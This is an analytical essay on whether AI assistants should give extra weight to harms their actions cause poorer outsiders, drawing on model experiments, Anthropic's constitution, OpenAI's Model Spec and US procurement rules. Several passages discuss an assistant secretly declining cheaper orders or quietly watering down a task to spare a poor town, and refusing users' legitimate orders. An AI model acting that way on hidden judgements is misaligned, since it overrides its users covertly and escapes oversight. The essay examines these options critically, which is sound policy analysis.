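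Shi and colleagues' own baselines cast doubt on their conclusion that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency to put productivity first. A simple rule favouring the best performers reached an efficiency score of 122, and no model got above 70. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, produced the least equal distribution of the 20 models, but was only about 14 per cent more efficient than a rule that always gave the next task to whichever recipient had received the fewest. A committed utilitarian would have produced far more output at that level of inequality. The recipients were also software with no income or needs, so the test is weak evidence about how models would treat poor people.

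In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about patients with rare diseases, each with two medically defensible options. The models put justice ahead of other principles, such as doing what is best for the patient, but mostly took justice to mean sharing resources equally rather than giving priority to the sickest.

The answers also depended on who was deciding. Models favoured justice when it was a committee, and moved towards the patient's benefit or wishes when it was clinicians or the patient. An assistant acts for one user, so its position is more like the patient's than the committee's. If the pattern carries over, a model might pay less attention to fairness as a personal assistant than when a researcher asks it to divide things among strangers.

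### Different questions get different answers

Several of these experiments included GPT-4o, and its results look contradictory. It favoured researchers from poor countries and valued a Japanese life above an American one. It rarely divided goods equally, but usually chose the equal division when given a menu of options. In the medical dilemmas, it preferred equal shares to prioritising those in greater need.

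Much of the conflict disappears once we compare the questions used in each experiment. The professor has one paper to give away and knows only the requesters' rank and country. An equal split is impossible, and need is one of the few reasons available for choosing. In the waiting-room experiment, the question is what an hour is worth to someone, and local wages are obvious evidence. Someone comparing lives in two countries has no good reason to prefer either, so small associations with the countries' names may decide the answer. Nobody is poor in the division problems, so a model could ignore equality there and still give weight to poverty elsewhere.

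An economist could reasonably send the paper to the researcher in Ethiopia and also estimate that an hour of that researcher's time would sell for less than an hour in Switzerland. An equity weight could then correct for the lower price, as it did for the hours of coughing on the delivery route.

The risk is that an assistant does only half of this. If a developer asks a model to estimate the harm to outsiders in dollars, it may use market prices, which put a lower value on poorer people's losses. If the developer asks which group should be spared, the model may favor the poorer group. The two prompts could lead to opposite decisions about the same order, even though no one chose a policy on income.

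### The trade-off nobody has tested

No published experiment seems to test whether an assistant will benefit its own user at the expense of poorer people outside the conversation, which is the choice that a penalty for harm to third parties would govern. The nearest work covers parts of this choice. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) examines whether an agent stays loyal to the person it represents while talking to someone with opposing interests, but that person is in the conversation and can argue back. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studies people who bargain in groups of three with help from AI, where a trade between two players changes the options left for the third. Neither paper appears to vary how rich the affected people are.

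The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could give an assistant the shopkeeper's order, state that it will cost 2,000 townspeople one cent each, and vary the shopkeeper's saving until the assistant switches from declining to ordering. Suppose it switches at $30 when the townspeople earn $50,000 and at $150 when they earn $5,000. Its behaviour then implies an equity weight of five, the ratio of the two savings. A general tendency to protect outsiders would raise both savings by the same proportion, so it would not change the ratio.

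The prompt should give the loss in dollars. If it mentioned only smoke, the model might assign a lower dollar value to the poorer town's coughing, as GLM did with waiting, and that would hide some or all of the equity weight. The researcher would also have to repeat the test with the towns in a different order and with the assistant in different jobs, because either change could affect the result as much as the townspeople's income does.

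## Distributional judgments made by a commercial product

A company that ran this experiment might discover that its assistant already gave the poorer town a weight of five. It would have to keep that weight, choose another or try to train it away, and each choice would affect people who have never dealt with the company. An obvious objection is that a business should not make such choices at all. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

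- Equity weights express political values that people dispute.
- A company has no public mandate to choose between those values.
- Its users have not agreed to the weights.
- Therefore, its product should not apply them.

The conclusion follows only if a product may never act on a disputed value without a mandate or its users' agreement, a standard few products could meet.

### How much people dispute the weights

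Few economists deny that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, but they disagree about how much more and about whether anyone except a tax authority should act on it. The British Treasury still uses equity weights and the United States has withdrawn its own, so a company with customers in both countries can't follow both governments.

Making models more capable won't settle the dispute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values.

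So the premise holds for the size of the weights but much less for their direction. A company could more easily defend counting a very poor person's dollar one and a half times than counting it 25 times.

### Agencies, charity evaluators and companies

A government agency that uses equity weights acts under laws, and voters can replace the politicians in charge of it. A change of government can end the weights quickly. President Trump ordered the withdrawal of the American weights eleven days after taking office. Few people probably based their vote on the elasticity of marginal utility, but the government had published it, so its opponents knew what to attack.

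However, an agency has no mandate from people outside its country. Kenyan farmers don't vote in American or German elections, so they have given those countries' agencies no more authority to decide how much their losses count than they have given a company.

A charity evaluator has no public mandate. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, publishes the weights it uses to compare saving a life with raising a poor family's income. It gives the same value to doubling anyone's consumption for a year, whatever they start with, which amounts to an η of 1. Hardly anyone thinks GiveWell needs legislative approval for this. Donors can read the weights and give elsewhere if they disagree. Because GiveWell only advises on gifts, a bad weight means that some people miss out on help but lose nothing they already have.

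A company could publish its equity weights as openly as GiveWell does, but its position is more delicate because those weights would partly determine who has to breathe the smoke.

Some AI companies have given themselves a public purpose. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's charter is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and one of the five goals it measures progress against is that everyone shares AI's benefits. This gives Anthropic a reason to care about a poor town's loss. But Anthropic wrote the purpose itself, and "the benefit of humanity" doesn't settle how to weigh that loss against a customer's saving. The premise that a company has no mandate to choose the weights is therefore correct.

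### A weight of one has no mandate either

The main reply to the argument is that the company can't avoid choosing. Giving every dollar a weight of one is also a distributional judgement, and nobody gave the company a mandate for that either. Leaving out the penalty altogether would give the town's $20 a weight of zero, which is even harder to defend to the town.

Training involves similar choices. Companies shape their assistants partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer and pooling the responses. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this already gives different people's preferences different weights, depending on who does the rating. The developer may never have thought of this as a political decision.

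A defender of the weight of one can answer that it is at least the convention. Accountants and purchasing managers add up dollars without asking whose they are, so a customer would expect an assistant to do the same. A weight of one also leaves decisions about income distribution to the elected government, so a company that uses it claims less power than one that uses a weight of ten.

Like the argument for leaving redistribution to taxes, this answer works well for small harms within one country but poorly for harms abroad. The convention also has less authority than it seems to, since the British Treasury departs from it when distribution matters.

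The lack of a mandate is therefore a reason for the company to publish whatever weight it uses, keep that weight moderate and make it easy to change, but it doesn't show that the weight should equal one.

### Who would have to agree

Users can fairly complain if an assistant secretly turns down savings on their behalf. They could agree to the equity weights by choosing a product that describes those weights clearly. But considering only the users' agreement leaves out the people harmed, who have not agreed to anything and have the most to lose.

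Claude's constitution compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. A client can't waive those codes, so by this analogy the user's agreement isn't decisive. But a public authority writes the codes, usually after consulting the trade and the public. The comparison therefore supports protecting third parties, but not using an equity weight the company invented.

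A company could ask people about these judgments. OpenAI has invited the public to explain where they disagree with the balance in its latest rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Anthropic asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. Users are the easiest people for a company to reach, but a survey of users could entirely miss the poorer or distant third parties who are harmed.

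People may also exaggerate the weight they want. Suppose five people want weights of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 10, and the company uses the average, which is 4. The person who wants 10 can raise the average to 10 by asking for 40. If the company uses the median instead, the weight is 3 whether that person asks for 10 or 40, so exaggerating doesn't help. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly prove that, in a simplified model of people's preferences, nobody gains by misstating their view if people vote separately on each kind of case and an extra vote for an option never counts against it.

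The drawback is that votes don't record how much people care. If 10,000 users slightly prefer cheap orders and 2,000 townspeople badly want clean air, the users win. In the same model, such a rule can lose almost all of the total wellbeing when a small group has a great deal at stake and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this pattern in any of their four sets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. It seems more likely to arise between an assistant's users and the people its actions harm.

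### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic released the current version of its constitution on January 22, 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that the model may not always live up to it.

Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to consider harm to third parties. The factors they list for weighing a harm include its probability, its severity, how many people it affects, whether Claude is the direct cause, whether anyone consented, and "the vulnerability of those involved". Their example of vulnerability is about users. Claude should be more careful in consumer products, where vulnerable people may be talking to it, than when a developer connects to the model directly. The wording doesn't exclude vulnerable outsiders, but it includes no policy on poor towns.

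A separate list of values for Claude to balance includes equal and fair treatment of all individuals and the protection of vulnerable groups, in no particular order and without numerical weights. These two values could conflict in the shopkeeper's case. Equal treatment might mean counting every dollar the same or every hour of coughing the same, and only the second protects the town.

Claude would probably place the shopkeeper's order. It is supposed to avoid actions whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits, and $20 of harm spread thinly across a town doesn't clearly outweigh a $100 benefit. The user asked for the order, and the constitution holds instructed actions to a lower standard than actions Claude takes on its own initiative. Claude would also contribute to the harm only indirectly, because the supplier burns the fuel. But the smoke reaches 2,000 people who never consented to it.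 If Claude also counted each dollar of harm ten times because the town is poor, the harm would be twice the benefit and the answer could change. The constitution leaves that weighting to Claude's judgement.

Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that rules are more transparent and predictable than judgement, and make violations easier to identify. Those advantages matter a great deal here, because an outsider can dispute a published equity weight of three more easily than a disposition that no one has written down. Askell and Carlsmith also accept that rules make more sense when individual judgement may not be robust enough. Models' exchange rates between outcomes can more than double from one writing task to another, which suggests that their judgements about distribution may not be robust enough.

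The constitution rules out, or nearly rules out, secret equity weights. It warns against helping with a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why, which is what an assistant would be doing if it quietly picked the more expensive supplier to spare the town. It also asks Claude not to volunteer opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. If Claude applied a strong equity weight, its purchases would reflect an opinion about redistribution, and it is not obvious that a professional who avoids politics in conversation should be freer to act on political opinions than to voice them.

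### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI gives its models less freedom to pursue the public good. In March 2026, it wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It said that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

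In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without dwelling on the need to justify the business ethically. Tobacco does far more harm than the shopkeeper's smoke, so it would be hard to understand why an assistant that followed this example would still refuse the shopkeeper. But writing a plan that somebody else may carry out is different from placing an order.

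The current edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to do more than interpret specific instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two of the five values in terms that apply to outsiders. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Those circumstances plausibly include a town's poverty.

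But users can decide how the assistant handles most side effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old one and found that OpenAI had moved the principle about controlling and communicating side effects from "root" level to "user" level. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), users and developers can't override a root-level rule, but an explicit instruction from either can override a user-level one. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although an AI model he consulted responded that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do.

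The new text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also warns against models that decide for themselves what a user truly wants or what kind of future a society should have. The passage is mainly about reading users' intentions, so it doesn't prohibit weighting harm to outsiders. But its reason for the warning also applies to a hidden equity weight, which would substitute the model's judgement for people's. Under these rules, a weight would probably have to be a visible default, and a shopkeeper who told the assistant to ignore the smoke would normally get the order.

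### Guessing incomes

An assistant rarely knows what anyone earns, but this matters less for harms spread over a town, because the assistant can use a published average. With a reference income of $50,000 and η at 1, the shopkeeper's order is not worthwhile if the town's average income is $10,000 or less. If the true average is $5,000, an estimate would have to be more than double that to reverse the decision.

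Weighting harms is harder when the people affected are identifiable. Suppose an AI assistant is deciding for a landlord how much of a tenant's deposit to keep for a scratched floor. To weight the tenant's loss, it would have to infer an income from the tenant's job, address and perhaps name. Under the European Union's data protection law, automated processing of personal data to predict someone's economic situation is profiling. The tenant, unlike the landlord, never signed up for the product or accepted its privacy policy. A store of estimated incomes for millions of non-users would also interest lenders and advertisers, so a measure meant to protect poor people could compromise their privacy.

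Discrimination law is a further risk. Income is not usually a protected characteristic, but race and national origin often are, and both correlate with income. In some legal systems, a rule can be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group even if it never mentions that group. This matters most when an assistant helps to choose employees, tenants or borrowers, and hardly at all when the harm is something like smoke over a town.

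### Customers who can leave

If an assistant weighted users' benefits as well as harms to third parties, a richer user's savings would count for less, so it would serve the highest-paying customers worst. A company might be tempted to sell large businesses an unweighted version at a higher price. Its biggest customers could then pay to avoid the protection that weighting gives other people.

An assistant that applies equity weights only to third-party harms treats its customers alike, but they may still leave. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI expected developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to be less competitive, and the same applies to companies that make the models. Refusing a request also may not prevent the harm. If an assistant won't place a shopkeeper's order because filling it would send smoke over a poorer town, and the shopkeeper then places the order by hand,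 the town is still exposed to the smoke.

Refusing an order because its smoke would harm a poor town can do outsiders more harm than placing it, if the refusal drives the customer away. Suppose refusing spares the town $20 of harm but creates a 10 per cent chance that the shopkeeper switches to an assistant with no penalty for harming third parties. If the present assistant would have spared similar towns $300 of harm over the next year, the expected loss from refusing is $30, which exceeds the $20 saved. A company that cares only about poor towns should then have its assistant place the order.

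If every assistant used the same weight, users could not get a different one by switching assistants. Rival companies that agreed on a weight might breach competition law, so a government would probably have to set a common one.

### Political neutrality in federal purchasing

A developer that sells to the American government has another problem, because in July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Neutrality means, among other things, that developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

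Agencies have spent much of 2026 writing this into contracts. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft clause, including its principles, from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government. The GSA issued its policy on October 1 without waiting for formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The language took effect on October 19 and includes some of the changes industry groups wanted, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The Pentagon followed with its own guidance on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, described on October 23 in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

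It is uncertain whether an equity weight would break these rules. The 2025 order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology, so the name "equity weighting" could count against the method. A reviewer could also reasonably regard a weight of ten as a view about redistribution. The developer could answer that a weight of one is a view too, but it would be safer to display the weight and let the agency set it. The developer would still need to check that the contract keeps the order's exception for judgements the user can see. Most agencies would presumably choose a weight of one, because the government's guidance on regulatory analysis no longer suggests any other.

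These rules cover what the government buys, and a company can sell a different version to everyone else.

### Six designs for the shopkeeper's order

The objections and obstacles affect some designs much more than others. In the table, the shopkeeper earns the reference income of $50,000, saves $100 and causes 2,000 people with incomes of $5,000 to lose one cent each. The assistant places the order only if the score is above zero.

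| Design | Harm counted | Score | Decision | Income data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of one | $20 | $80 | Order | None |
| Official weight, current American guidance | $20 | $80 | Order | None |
| Official weight, British formula | $399 | −$299 | Decline | Town's median income |
| Country weight capped at 5, town in a poor country | $100 | $0 | Decline | Country's average income |
| Country weight capped at 5, town in a rich country | $20 | $80 | Order | Country's average income |
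| Equal value for the same injury | $200 | −$100 | Decline | None |
| Limit of $1 a year per resident | $20 | $80 | Order until the town reaches the limit | None |
| User decides | $20, shown to the user | – | Up to the shopkeeper | None |

An equity weight of one, which counts a dollar of harm the same whoever bears it, is simple, private and familiar, but it is the only design considered here that never protects a poor town more than the town could pay for.

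Using official weights is the best available answer to the complaint that the company has no mandate to make these judgments, because it can rely on a government's mandate instead. But the assistant's decisions then change whenever the government changes its guidance. With the American elasticity of 1.4, the town's harm counts as about $500. An assistant that followed American guidance could have declined the order in December 2024 and placed it in February 2025, though nothing had happened to the town. Governments also designed these weights for public projects and have published money values for only some kinds of harm. The company still has to decide which government to follow when the user and the town are in different countries.

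Capped country-level weights avoid profiling because they need only a published average income, but like the German ones, they ignore poverty within countries. The same 2,000 people get five times as much protection in a country with an average income of $5,000 as in one with an average of $50,000. This is tolerable for harms that reach whole populations, such as those from carbon emissions, but much worse for smoke over one town.

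Giving the same injury the same value everywhere follows from the idea that an hour of coughing is as bad for one person as for another. That idea is much less disputed than any view about what money is worth to the poor, which this design doesn't require. The single American value of life is a precedent. The company has to choose the common value. The table uses ten cents, the amount people on $50,000 would pay to avoid the smoke, but at anything below five cents the assistant would place the order. The design doesn't help people who lose money instead of health. If each person lost the cent through a higher electricity bill, the harm would stay at $20 and the assistant would still place the order.

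### A floor under each group

Instead of giving poor people's losses more weight in every decision, a developer could limit how much any group may lose in total. Wojtowicz and colleagues call the limit a welfare floor. The system makes total wellbeing as large as possible on the condition that nobody falls below the floor, and they prove that this has the same effect as maximising a weighted total:

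sum of (ordinary weight + extra weight) × wellbeing.

The extra weight applies only to people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

Applying their idea to the town extends it, since their model uses people's preferences about how an AI system should decide, not the dollar cost of smoke. Suppose assistants receive 300 orders a year like the shopkeeper's. A hundred would save the user $100 each, a hundred $60 and a hundred $30, and each order costs every resident one cent. Without a limit, all 300 pass, and each resident loses $3. With a limit of $1 per resident, only 100 orders can go ahead, and the best choice is the hundred that save $100 each.

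An equity weight of at least three and less than five would have given the same result, because it makes the town's $20 count for between $60 and $100. The limit costs users $9,000 in savings and spares the town $4,000. With only 80 orders, the limit would have made no difference, and the town's weight would have stayed at one.

A limit suits diffuse harms well, because losing a cent is harmless until thousands of such losses fall on the same people. A limit is also easier to explain than an elasticity. A rule such as "No neighbourhood loses more than a dollar a head" resembles a safety code, and anyone can say whether they think a dollar is too much.

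The limit would be hard to apply in practice. The company would have to keep a running total of harm for every town, and it couldn't see the harm done by other companies' assistants. Five companies with a limit of $1 each could together cost a resident $5. Orders also arrive one at a time, so an assistant that accepted them in sequence might use up the limit on $30 savings by March. A penalty that rose as the town approached its limit would reduce this waste. A limit on a group's average loss can also be met while one resident loses a great deal.

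The limit doesn't depend on income unless the developer ties it to income. With a limit of $1 per person, a rich town gets the same protection as a poor one, although a dollar matters less in the rich town. Setting the limit at 0.02 per cent of income would allow a loss of $1 for someone earning $5,000 and $10 for someone earning $50,000.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested floors on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Under three methods without floors, including the standard way of training on pooled ratings, some people did worse than if the model had picked answers at random. Floors prevented losses beyond the chosen level but lowered average wellbeing, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of that drop came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate without making everyone else much worse off. The researchers don't settle who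 should set the floors, and they acknowledge that floors concentrate power in whoever does.

### Telling the user

The last design leaves the decision to the shopkeeper. The assistant reports that the cheaper supplier saves $100 but sends slightly more smoke over a town of 2,000 poor people, who would each pay about a cent to avoid it. This design fits OpenAI's rules best and raises no question about the company's mandate. It also lets the shopkeeper suggest a better option, such as paying the town.

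Leaving the choice to the user lets the person who gains from the harm decide whether it happens. The shopkeeper has no more of a mandate from the town than the company has. Some users would choose the cleaner supplier, but this is weak protection because it depends on the user's generosity.

An assistant's wording can also reintroduce the weights. Reporting "$20 of harm" uses the town's willingness to pay, and reporting "$200 of harm" multiplies that value by a weight of ten. Describing the people and the smoke, as above, gives the shopkeeper the facts without weighing the harm first.

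An agent that places hundreds of orders a day cannot stop to ask about each one. Askell and Carlsmith count excessive warnings and unnecessary questions among the faults that make an assistant annoying. The user could instead choose a setting once, perhaps with options to ignore harm to outsiders, count it at face value or give more weight to poorer people. But many users would never open the menu, so the company would still choose the weight for them by setting the default.
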